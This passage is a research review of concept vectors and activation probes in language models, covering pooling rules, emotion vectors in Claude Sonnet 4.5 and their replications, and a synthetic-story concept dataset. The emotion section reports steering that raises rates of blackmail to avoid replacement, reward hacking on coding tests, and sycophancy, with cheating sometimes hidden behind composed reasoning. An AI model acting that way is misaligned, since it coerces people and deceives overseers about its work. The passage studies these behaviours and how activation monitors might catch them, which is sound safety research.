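| Softmax | Weighted average in which higher scores get more weight |
| Attention | Weighted average in which a second learned direction sets the weights |

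*PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 such strategies, including averages over only the names in a text or only its subjects, verbs and objects.

The best rule for combining token scores depends on how the concept is spread over the text. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose scores vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The mean then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the maximum is typically about 2.5. If a single token scores 5, the mean rises by about 0.05, which is too little to distinguish from noise, but the maximum doubles, which is easy to detect. If every token instead scores 0.5 higher, the mean rises by five standard deviations, while the maximum rises by roughly one, from about 2.5 to 3.0. The maximum should therefore work better for a concept like "car", which covers part of a picture, than for a faint tone that runs through an entire letter.

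Using the maximum token score also produces more false alarms in longer texts, because each token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If token scores were independent, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of texts with 256 tokens would flag about 98% of texts with 10,000. A monitor for long conversations would need a higher threshold or a rule such as the maximum of rolling means, so that a single odd token doesn't trigger it.

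The term "max pooling" can refer to two operations. Goldberg and colleagues score each token and keep the highest score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) instead take the highest value of each activation coordinate across all tokens, then apply the probe. The order matters for the maximum but not for the mean. If two tokens have the activations (3,0) and (0,3) and the concept vector is (1,−1), their scores are 3 and −3, so the highest score is 3. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives (3,3), which scores 0.

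*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* got its best results on social and governance topics in company reporting with the second version, and on environmental topics with the last token. Environmental topics were the easiest to detect, so the last token may already have contained a good enough summary of the sentence.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the maximum over all tokens did worse than using the last token in every case. But the directions used for both were fitted to activations at the last token, and the paper notes that the maximum might have done better with a direction fitted to all tokens. A comparison of pooling rules is only fair if each rule has a vector that suits it.

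### Detection in pictures and text

Goldberg and colleagues classify a sample as containing the concept if its highest token score exceeds a threshold. This is ordinary max pooling, which AxBench had also used, so they mainly add the explanation and a much broader test. They tested CLIP and Llama on pictures, and Llama and a Qwen embedding model on text. They made the vectors in several ways, with and without labels. The table shows F1 scores in Llama for linear probes trained on labelled tokens.

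| Dataset | Last token | Mean | Summary activation | Prompting | Highest token | Highest token, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Pascal (objects and their parts) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| PERSUADE (counterclaims and rebuttals in student essays) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
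| El Capitan (topics in software reviews) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in Reddit comments) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

For pictures, the summary activation is that of a special token that collects information from the whole picture. For text, it is the average activation of all the tokens, and a separate vector is trained on these averages. The fixed rule in the last column sets the threshold so that 10% of the in-concept tokens in the validation data exceed it.

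The highest token was best on all six datasets, by up to 0.14 over the strongest alternative. Across all models and kinds of vector, except those from sparse autoencoders, it was best in 47 of 48 comparisons on these datasets. But high-scoring tokens are still not a reliable sign of emotions here, since an F1 of 0.45 is what a detector would get if it missed 55% of the emotional comments and 55% of its detections were wrong.

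Some of the highest token's lead may come from the choice of vectors. The last-token, mean and highest-token columns all use vectors trained on individual tokens, which suits the highest token best. The text results suggest that this matters. The summary activation is also an average, but it uses a vector trained for averages, and it beat the ordinary mean on all three text datasets. It was still well behind the highest token. A last-token probe trained on last tokens would have been a useful addition.

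The comparison with prompting is also uneven. The researchers asked Llama "Is the concept of c present in the following?", replacing c with the concept's name, and counted only "Yes" as a detection. The prompt included no examples and did not define concepts such as rebuttal. The vector methods learned from labelled examples, and the researchers used labelled validation data to choose the best layer and threshold for each concept. So the table does not show how the highest-token method would compare with a carefully written prompt or a more capable model.

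The fixed rule needs less tuning and still beat the best alternative on five of the six datasets in the table. On PERSUADE, its score fell from 0.64 to 0.52, below the summary activation's 0.55. The fixed rule also needs more detailed labels than the tuned version, because finding the top 10% of in-concept tokens requires someone to mark which tokens belong to the concept. Choosing a threshold by F1 only requires knowing which texts contain the concept.

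Two artificial datasets gave less informative results. Nearly every method could recognise the shapes and colours of single objects. For sarcasm, the highest-scoring token was best in only one of eight comparisons, though four of the other seven had no clear winner. In that dataset, GPT-4o wrote neutral text around real sarcastic tweets and created the non-sarcastic examples by expanding sincere rewrites. The label therefore correlates with whether a text contains an unedited human tweet, which a vector for "sarcastic" might partly detect.

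### What the best threshold reveals about the tail

Goldberg and colleagues tested whether only a few tokens carry the signal by varying the share of in-concept tokens that exceed the threshold. High accuracy for the highest token could not show this, because that token would also work well if nearly all in-concept tokens scored far above the background. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5–10% exceeded the threshold, and it fell as they lowered the threshold to include more. Most samples with the concept had at most about one SuperActivator for every five labelled tokens.

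This rules out a broad separation between the two distributions, but two ordinary normal distributions would produce the same peak, so it does not show that the tail is unusual. Suppose the out-of-concept scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the in-concept scores have the same distribution shifted up by 1.8. About 40% of in-concept tokens then score above the 98th percentile of out-of-concept tokens, as in the real data. Suppose also that each picture has 256 patches with independent scores, and that half of the pictures contain the concept, which covers 50 patches when present. F1 then peaks at a threshold of about 3.35, which 6% of in-concept tokens exceed. If the concept covers only 20 patches, about 10% exceed the threshold where F1 peaks.

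A detector finds the concept if just one of the 50 concept patches exceeds the threshold, but it gives a false alarm if any of the 256 patches in a picture without the concept does, so the best threshold is high. The in-concept distribution also becomes more skewed in deeper layers, which is better evidence for a special tail because a uniform shift would not change the skew.

For directions from sparse autoencoders, however, performance hardly changed with the share of tokens above the threshold, and the mean token score worked about as well as the highest (both had an F1 of 0.58 on COCO). Goldberg and colleagues suggest that training for sparsity reduces the contrast between the strongest and the moderate scores. Another likely reason is that each of these directions is inactive on most tokens, so averaging over them adds little noise. The autoencoder directions did not improve detection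 overall, since a linear probe in the same model, CLIP, reached an F1 of 0.79 on COCO with the highest token score.

### Finding where the concept is

Researchers can locate a concept by mapping the token scores, which made the dog appear to be a person. They can also use an attribution method, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to some quantity. LIME, for example, hides random parts of a picture and fits a simple model of how the quantity changes. Goldberg and colleagues applied nine such methods to the average cosine similarity between the token activations and a target vector.

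Attribution methods usually use the concept vector as their target. An alternative is a local target, the average activation of the SuperActivators in the same picture or text. In one kitchen photograph, the map for "person" based on the concept vector also highlighted jars and pans, while the map based on the local target concentrated on the person. For linear probes in Llama, the local target matched or improved the F1 of all nine methods on COCO and PERSUADE, though many gains were small, such as from 0.49 to 0.50 for LIME on COCO.

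The next table compares the best of the nine methods with the raw token scores, again for linear probes in Llama. F1 here measures how much the map overlaps the region or passage that people labelled.

| Dataset | Raw token scores | Best method, concept vector as target | Best method, local target |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Pascal | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
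| PERSUADE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| El Capitan | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GoEmotions | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

On COCO and GoEmotions, the raw scores beat all nine methods with either target, even though they looked so noisy at the start and take almost no compute. On OpenSurfaces, they did far worse. The local target is therefore a fairly dependable improvement for someone who already uses an attribution method, but it makes sense to check the raw scores first.

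Raw scores were less accurate when the researchers scored tokens by their similarity to the local target, the average of a few activations, instead of the concept vector. F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.50 on COCO and from 0.52 to 0.42 on GoEmotions. This is probably because the average contains everything those tokens represent. The local target for "animal" in the mirror photograph would include the dog's colour and the glass in front of it, so patches of the mirror could score high without showing the dog.

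The comparison of targets also includes only samples with at least one SuperActivator, since the local target does not exist without one. This excludes the pictures and texts where the detector missed the concept, which is probably hardest to locate in those samples.

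## 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and attempts to replicate them

Emotions in Reddit comments had the lowest detection scores of the six datasets in the last section. Real comments are short and often ambiguous. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) avoided this problem by having the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write more than 200,000 stories about characters with a known emotion. The emotion vectors from these stories could make the model more or less likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a programming task.

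Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles an emotional person's and arises partly from internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model has subjective experiences.

### From stories to vectors

The list contains 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each one, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a harsh restaurant review. This makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the emotion through actions, body language, dialogue and thoughts. The vectors then came from these steps:

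1. Run the model on each story and average the activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average the results over all stories for the emotion, which gives m.
3. Subtract the average over all 171 emotions, m̄, which gives u = m − m̄.
4. Run the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and find the principal components of the activations, the perpendicular directions p₁, p₂, … along which they vary most. Keep enough of them to explain half of the variance.
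5. Remove these directions from the vector: v = u − (u · p₁)p₁ − (u · p₂)p₂ − …

The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the topics cancel in the third step, and a vector for joy can't simply represent weddings. But Claude generated the events in each story, so anything it tends to write about when a character is joyful remains in the vector.

The contrast class here is other emotions, so the "afraid" vector points from the average emotion towards fear. It leaves out whatever all 171 emotions have in common, including that the text is emotional at all.

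Sofroniew and colleagues added the last two steps because things unrelated to emotion sometimes changed the scores. Suppose an emotion vector is (3,4) and neutral text varies mostly along (1,0). With the emotion vector scaled to length 1, a neutral text with the activation (10,0) scores 6. Removing the part of the emotion vector along (1,0) leaves (0,4), and the same text scores 0. This also removes any part of the emotion that lay along (1,0).

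This cleaning also misses confounds that hardly vary in neutral dialogues. For example, frightened characters in the stories often have sweaty palms and pounding hearts, which rarely come up in neutral dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues say the vectors probably still contain some confounds. They also report that the cleaning reduced fluctuations between tokens, but that their main findings held without it.

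### Tests on new text

Sofroniew and colleagues ran the vectors on a large collection of documents and chats, and the highest-scoring passages for each vector matched its emotion. Adding a vector also directly raised the probability of related words, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for "desperate". These results are reassuring, but a vector that mostly represented emotional vocabulary would produce them too.

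A better test varies only the dose in a message from a user who says they took Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. The researchers read the activation at the last token before the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, the score for "afraid" rose as the dose became life-threatening, while the score for "calm" fell.

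In a variant of this test, the user feels great and asks for more Tylenol after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses, but in later layers the "terrified" score was higher for 8,000. The user expresses no fear in either case, so the vector must be responding to the model's assessment of the situation. Negation also had a clearer effect in later layers. At the emotion word, the scores for feeling and not feeling an emotion were similar in early layers, but in late layers the score for not feeling it dropped to almost zero.

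The scores mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next stretch of text rather than a lasting mood. In eight conversations where the user's emotion should differ from the reply's, scores just before the reply correlated weakly with scores at the end of the user's message (r = 0.11) but strongly with scores in the reply itself (r = 0.87).

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters felt one of 15 emotions but might hide it or talk about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents its scores were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages contained little recognisable emotion. The classifier had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. This doesn't rule out a lasting state, since the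 model could store it nonlinearly or retrieve it through attention when needed.

### Preferences between activities

If emotion vectors influence behaviour, they should affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

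They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and scored the tokens that described the activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" score had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo score, and the "hostile" score had a correlation of −0.74. These correlations could simply mean that the model avoids harmful activities and that descriptions of harmful activities score high for hostility.

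Steering provides better evidence. Adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens of an activity raised its Elo score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time against some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). But many of these vectors are similar or nearly opposite, so they amount to far fewer than 35 independent tests.

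The experiment doesn't show how the vector changes the choice. Adding the bliss vector to the words "format data into tables" might strengthen the model's preference for that task, or it might make the phrase represent a more pleasant activity. The steering was also strong, with an added vector half as long as a typical activation.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

In the blackmail test, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system will replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. In the cheating test, it has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no legitimate solution can pass them all. It can admit this or exploit a flaw in the tests (reward hacking). The table shows how often it blackmailed or cheated when steered with two of the vectors. Steering strengths are fractions of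 an activation's typical length.

| Test | Strength | No steering | Adding "desperate" | Subtracting "desperate" | Adding "calm" | Subtracting "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, one scenario | 0.05 | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating, one task | 0.05 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating, seven tasks | 0.1 | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the change from 5% to 70% as a fourteen-fold increase. One figure comes from pushing the model towards desperation and the other from pushing it away, so the change from the model's normal behaviour is smaller.

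The results for other emotions make it unlikely that the vectors work only by making the model feel better or worse, in the functional sense. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and subtracting "nervous" increased it. Adding a little anger also increased it, but with a lot of anger the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Subtracting a lot of calm had the same effect. The researchers didn't count these cases as blackmail, so the blackmail rate can fall while the behaviour gets worse.

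The blackmail results come from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version never blackmailed in this scenario because it too often recognised it as a test, and Anthropic says it rarely blackmails in general. Sofroniew and colleagues also caution that emotion vectors are only one of many causes of such behaviour. Steering shows what happens when desperation is stronger than usual, but not how much desperation contributes without steering. Some evidence comes from unsteered runs, where "desperate" scores were higher on versions of the prompt that led to more blackmail, but the researchers compared only six versions and the correlation was imperfect.

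In the cheating test, only some interventions were visible in the model's reasoning. Reducing calm produced text in capitals and a question about whether the model was supposed to cheat. Increasing desperation could lead to just as much cheating while the reasoning seemed composed. In that case, someone reading only the text would have missed the cause, which is an argument for measuring activations directly.

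Making the model calmer all the time has a drawback, because adding the "calm", "happy" or "loving" vector also made it more sycophantic. Subtracting them made it harsher. For example, when a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally disagreed politely. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, it called the ability a gift. With "calm" subtracted at the same strength, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

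### The same recipe in Gemma 2

Anthropic did not release its stories or code, and outsiders can't read Claude's activations. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, therefore repeated the method on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Hollowell used the original prompt to generate another 205,200 stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then ran them through Gemma. Hollowell checked 300 of the stories by hand, and 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

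The replication examined how the vectors are arranged and did not test steering. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). In Claude, the first principal component of the 171 vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. These figures use the 45 emotions for which an older study had collected ratings.

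In Gemma, the correlation for valence was 0.72. With only 45 emotions, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference from Claude could be due to chance. The correlation for arousal was 0.67, almost the same as in Claude, but it appeared reliably only from layer 27 of 46 onwards, and only when Hollowell computed the components from all 171 emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell had required each correlation to hold across layers and sets of emotions, and so does not count arousal as replicated.

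Gemma may still have a representation of arousal. Principal components are ordered by how much variance they explain, and the second and third explained similar shares (13.4% and 11.6%), so a small change in the list of emotions can mix the two or swap their order. At layer 26, the second component alone had a correlation of 0.41 with arousal, but the best combination of the second and third reached 0.71. The representation of arousal therefore seems more stable than the second component. Sofroniew and colleagues had also noticed that arousal was spread over these two components in some layers, so their result might have failed Hollowell's stricter test.

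Hollowell also repeated the analysis using only the token embeddings and found much of the same structure. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the correlation with valence was 0.48. Only arousal was nearly absent, with a correlation of 0.18. Stories about similar emotions use similar words, so this structure is weak evidence that a model infers emotions from context. The Tylenol test is much better evidence, because only the dose changes and the words stay the same.

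The cleaning step raised the correlation in Gemma modestly, from 0.68 to 0.72 for valence and from 0.62 to 0.67 for arousal.

### The right passage but the wrong token

To see what the vectors respond to in ordinary text, Hollowell ran them on 47,274 documents (25 million tokens) and found the highest-scoring token for each vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), this token was a numeral, a punctuation mark or symbol, a space, or a function word such as "the", none of which has anything to do with emotion. The true share of vectors with an irrelevant top token is probably higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining tokens were relevant.

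Numerals were the most common type, with 36 vectors peaking on them. These numerals came from chats in which placeholders such as "NAME_1" replace people's names. In a sentence saying that NAME_1 was overjoyed, the highest score could fall on the "1". Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit in the same document.

Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often than the emotion vectors did in the same test (66.0% vs. 51.5%), so part of the problem has little to do with emotions. Some tokens probably have unusual activations that produce extreme scores on many directions, and a search through 25 million tokens will find them.

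Hollowell also checked how often the peak falls on the emotion word itself when the text contains it. Among the 20 highest-scoring documents for each vector, 148 in total contained the word, and the peak fell on it in only 9 of them (6.1%). That is still far above chance, since the top documents averaged about 1,150 tokens and a random token would hit a word that occurs once about 0.1% of the time.

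These misses are less surprising given how the vectors were made. The stories never contained the emotion word, so the vectors come entirely from text that conveys the emotion without naming it. The vectors are also averages over whole stories, so they are suited to recognising a passage with a certain emotion, and there is no particular reason for the score to peak at the word that names it.

Hollowell concludes that the vectors reliably find emotional passages, but that the highest-scoring token is often not where the emotion is. The text around that token usually fits the emotion. Every vector also scored its own stories at least one standard deviation above ordinary text, but this is weaker evidence because the vectors came from those stories. The conclusion is compatible with using the highest-scoring token to decide whether a text contains a concept, because a detector can be right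 about the text even if that token is a comma.

The misplaced peaks may not be errors. Hollowell cites earlier work showing that transformers collect some information about sentiment at punctuation marks and names, so the model may store the emotion of "NAME_1 was overjoyed" partly at the name. Hollowell suggests removing the emotion directions only at such tokens and checking whether the model's output changes, but has not run this experiment.

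Even a passage that fits a vector's emotion may not show that the vector represents that emotion in particular. The 16 fear vectors that Hollowell examined had 320 top passages between them, but only 72 different peaks. In these passages, the vectors collectively responded to racing hearts. The story prompt probably contributed by asking for physical sensations, which frightened, nervous and panicked characters share. Removing the components of neutral text would not help, because pounding hearts are rare in such text.

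Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors for early signs of bad behaviour. In the blackmail test, "desperate" scores also rose when Claude read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. A monitor would therefore have to distinguish the model's own reasoning from text it is reading. Hollowell's results suggest it should also average scores over passages, so that one strange token doesn't trigger an alarm.

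### Smaller models and fewer stories

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tried the method on two smaller models: Apertus-8B, whose developers published its training data as well as its weights, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and both models processed both sets of stories. Each average was taken over nine stories instead of 1,200, so its random error should be more than ten times as large.

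Valence still appeared, and its correlation with human ratings reached 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. These are the best results from 31 and 40 layers, respectively, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues reported one layer chosen by its depth and used a different source of human ratings. We therefore can't conclude that Gemma represents valence more clearly than Claude does.

The correlation with valence also peaked at opposite depths in the two models. In Apertus, it was close to zero in the first half of the network, then rose sharply. In Gemma, it was high in the early layers and collapsed around layer 18. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed little there, so Gemma probably still represented valence. For example, if valence explains 20% of the variance and another property grows from 19% to 21%, that property becomes the first component. The reported correlation with valence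 can then fall to almost nothing even though the valence direction hasn't changed.

The correlation for arousal depended mostly on which model had written the stories. With stories by Apertus, it never exceeded 0.21 in either model, but with stories by Gemma, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, though they did not check this. A weak arousal axis may therefore be due more to the stories than to the model being tested.

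### Changing the method or the precision

The replications stayed fairly close to the original method. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared two ways of making vectors for 20 emotions. In one, the model writes ten stories per emotion, and the activation is taken from the middle of each story. In the other, the model reads three prepared passages, and the activation is taken from the last token.

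Jeong judged the vectors by their average cosine similarity to one another, where lower means better separated. Writing gave lower similarity in all seven comparisons, for example 0.44 against 0.60 in Mistral 7B. But the two methods also differ in the number of texts and the choice of token. Noise can also make vectors look better separated, since vectors of pure noise would be almost perpendicular.

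Steering worked in all nine models tested. A separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 pairs of texts, so these vectors affect what small models write.

More puzzlingly, none of the opposite emotions had negative similarities. The value for "happy" and "sad" in the small model SmolLM2 was 0.32, while in Claude such pairs were negative. Jeong suggests that activations in small models crowd into a narrow range of directions. The contrast class may be a simpler explanation, because Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text rather than the average over emotions. Suppose that becoming emotional at all adds s, and that happiness then adds e and sadness −e, with s and e perpendicular. The cosine similarity is

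(s + e) · (s − e) / (|s + e| |s − e|) = (|s|² − |e|²) / (|s|² + |e|²)

If s is 1.4 times as long as e, the similarity is 0.32. Subtracting the average of the two emotion vectors from each one removes s and makes them exact opposites, with a similarity of −1.

A second study, Jeong's *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), applied the same procedure to 12 models. For each model, Jeong computed the similarities between all pairs of 21 emotions, and compared these similarities between models using rank correlations. Among the instruction-tuned models from five families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. All the models read the same passages, so part of the agreement may come from the passages' vocabulary, as Hollowell's test with embeddings suggests.

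In these five families, the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model agreed at 0.92 or above, but in the remaining model, Gemma 3 1B, they agreed at only 0.19. Activations in Gemma's base version nearly all point the same way, so Jeong considers comparisons with it unreliable. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that training Claude as an assistant raised its scores for emotions like "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered them for "playful". They used the same vectors before and after training, assuming that the directions stay the same. The high agreement Jeong found in the five families is consistent with that assumption but doesn't test it, since all the directions could rotate together and leave every similarity unchanged.

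The agreement largely disappeared when only the procedure changed. The table shows rank correlations between two sets of vectors from the same model, where 1 means the similarities are in the same order.

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight details of the writing method | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Numerical precision, 16-bit or 8-bit | 0.22 | 0.53 |

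The eight details include the prompts, the number of samples, the layer, the token and what to subtract. Changing them all at once left almost no agreement, so two studies that both say they extracted vectors from generated stories may have very different vectors. Jeong did not vary the details one at a time, and tested only these two models. The paper is inconsistent about the second row. In one place it describes one of the two sets as 8-bit, which would make the second and third rows the same comparison, although their results differ.

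The result in the last row would be more alarming if both versions of each model had used the same stories, because people often run models at 8-bit precision to save memory. Each version wrote its own stories, and a small rounding difference can change one word, after which the rest of the text may differ. There were also very few stories to average over. Jeong ran five prompts ten times per emotion with a setting that always picks the most probable token, so each prompt should produce the same text every time, leaving at most five different stories per emotion.

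Hollowell kept the stories fixed and compared 16-bit with 32-bit precision in Gemma 2. The cosine similarity between the two versions of each vector was above 0.999. That test used a different model and a smaller change in precision, so it does not show how 8-bit rounding affects the vectors. Running the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of Mistral and Llama on the same stories would separate the effect of rounding from the effect of different text.

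## 1,036 pairs of concepts from synthetic stories

Jeong made each emotion vector from a handful of stories, while Sofroniew and colleagues used 1,200 per emotion. Scherbakov and colleagues measured how many stories a vector needs before its direction stabilizes. They adapted this story-based method to 1,036 concepts related to AI safety, from honesty to reward hacking, and extracted vectors from Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

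### Defining a concept by its opposite

Sofroniew and colleagues made each emotion's vector by comparing that emotion with the average of all 171. Scherbakov and colleagues object that most emotions on such lists are unpleasant, so a "calm" vector made this way largely points from unpleasant to pleasant, and that it changes whenever the list does. They instead contrast calm with anxiety, so that these two concepts determine the direction.

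For each pair, a person supplies only a sentence or two of guidance. For reward hacking, the guidance contrasts an agent that works towards the real goal with one that exploits the reward system to get credit without achieving it. A language model then invents a setup, with a character and a situation, and writes one story for each side. It does this for ten setups in each of ten genres, such as diary, news and fable, and in five languages: English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. Two models each wrote a full set, making 10 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 stories per side. The dataset, Feature Stories, contains 2,072,000 stories and cost about $500, or $0.48 per pair.

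The shared setup gives both sides the same topic, but their words still differ. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. A classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases sorted the English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986. High scores on new stories are therefore weak evidence that a vector represents anything beyond vocabulary.

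To test this, Scherbakov and colleagues took ten pairs, replaced the 60 most distinctive words in each with neutral nouns such as "place", and recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The lowest similarity, for a utilitarian style of argument, was 0.78. Most of the vectors evidently don't depend on a few distinctive words, although the remaining vocabulary might still separate the stories.

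### How many stories a direction needs

The table shows medians over all pairs, and each range covers the three models.

| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine similarity of two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500, in matched pairs | – | 0.994–0.995 |

With 8 stories per side, a vector already sorts new stories well, yet another 8 stories give a quite different vector. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, the true means of the two groups are 4 apart, and stories scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. Averaging 8 stories leaves a variance of 1/8 in each coordinate of each mean, so the error in the difference has a squared length of about 100 × 2/8 = 25. The true difference has a squared length of 16. Two estimates share the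 true part but have unrelated errors, so their cosine similarity is about

16 / (16 + 25) = 0.39

More than half of each estimated vector, by squared length, is error. The two groups don't differ along the error, so it only reduces their separation. The groups are 4 standard deviations apart along the true vector and 2.5 along the estimated one, which still gives an AUROC of 0.96. Real stories scatter more in some directions than in others, which may be why the real AUROC was lower. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* gives a general theory of this effect, in which a few examples are more effective when the scatter covers more dimensions.

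The error matters more outside the stories, because other texts may differ systematically in its direction and steering also pushes the model that way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that vectors from more examples steered better even though they were shorter. We would expect this shortening from the example, because error adds length. The vector is about 6.4 long with 8 stories and approaches 4 as the number of stories grows.

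The variance of a difference in means falls as 1/N, as Wenkmann and Garreau found for random examples. With N stories on each side, the expected agreement between two vectors is therefore about

1 / (1 + r/N)

where r measures how much the stories scatter compared with the true difference. The results for 8 stories imply an r between 9 and 12.5. This predicts an agreement of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which matches the table.

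For 500 stories, however, the formula predicts only about 0.98. The observed value is higher, probably because these samples kept each story with its opposite, which cancelled the effects of their shared setup. The samples of 8 and 128 drew the two sides separately. The matched results imply an r of about 3, so matching helps about as much as using four times as many stories. Eight matched pairs should then agree at about 0.75 rather than 0.4, which gives a researcher with a small budget good reason to match them.

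Advice on sample size often overlooks whether a concept vector's direction is stable. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples per concept in image models, based on classification accuracy. But in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), several probes on a network that solves mazes were 78% to 85% accurate and still had unstable directions. More data also may not settle disagreements between methods. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used three methods to extract a direction for which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. Each method gave a different direction, and all three directions separated the cases cleanly.

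### Unseen languages, genres and writers

Scherbakov and colleagues also left out one language, genre or story-writing model at a time, made the vector from the remaining stories, and tested it on the omitted ones. The table gives the cosine similarity between this vector and one made only from the omitted stories.

| Left out | AUROC | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
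| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One writer | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

Changing which language model writes the stories hardly affects classification, but it noticeably changes the vector's direction. Sampling error cannot explain the change, because with 500 stories per side from each writer, it would still leave an agreement of about 0.99. If each vector consists of a shared part and a perpendicular part specific to its writer, the specific part makes up about 13% of the squared length. Using more stories from the same writer would make the estimate of that part more precise but would not remove it. The vectors may also contain habits that both models share, which this test would not detect.

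### Chat logs and web text

To find the concepts in real text, Scherbakov and colleagues scored 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text. For each side of each pair, they kept the 128 highest-scoring texts from each source and marked the tokens with the strongest scores. They then used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to judge whether the words around those tokens expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each model, and around 90% had 64 or more in the better of their two sources.

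This is a search for good examples, so it doesn't measure error rates on ordinary text. The candidates were the top 0.1% of texts, and the judge accepted a text if just one marked passage fit, yet only 49% to 54% passed. For a broad contrast such as formality against casualness, many random texts might pass too, so a random sample would be a useful comparison. The search also misses texts that express a concept but score low.

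The stories in *What are They Thinking?* (2026) would allow such counts. Each has three paragraphs of ten sentences, and the concept appears only in the two sentences that connect the paragraphs. Researchers can count how often a detector misses those two sentences or responds to the other 30. These stories are also synthetic, so measuring error rates in real conversations would still require labeling a random sample of them.

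Scherbakov and colleagues also repeated the Tylenol test from the emotion study and added ibuprofen and cough syrup. As a control, they varied the number of steps a user had walked. In all three models, some vectors rose with the doses and stayed nearly flat for the steps. The researchers had picked the two vectors per model whose rise with the doses most exceeded any rise with the steps, so the selection partly explains the flat control.

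### Steering towards either side

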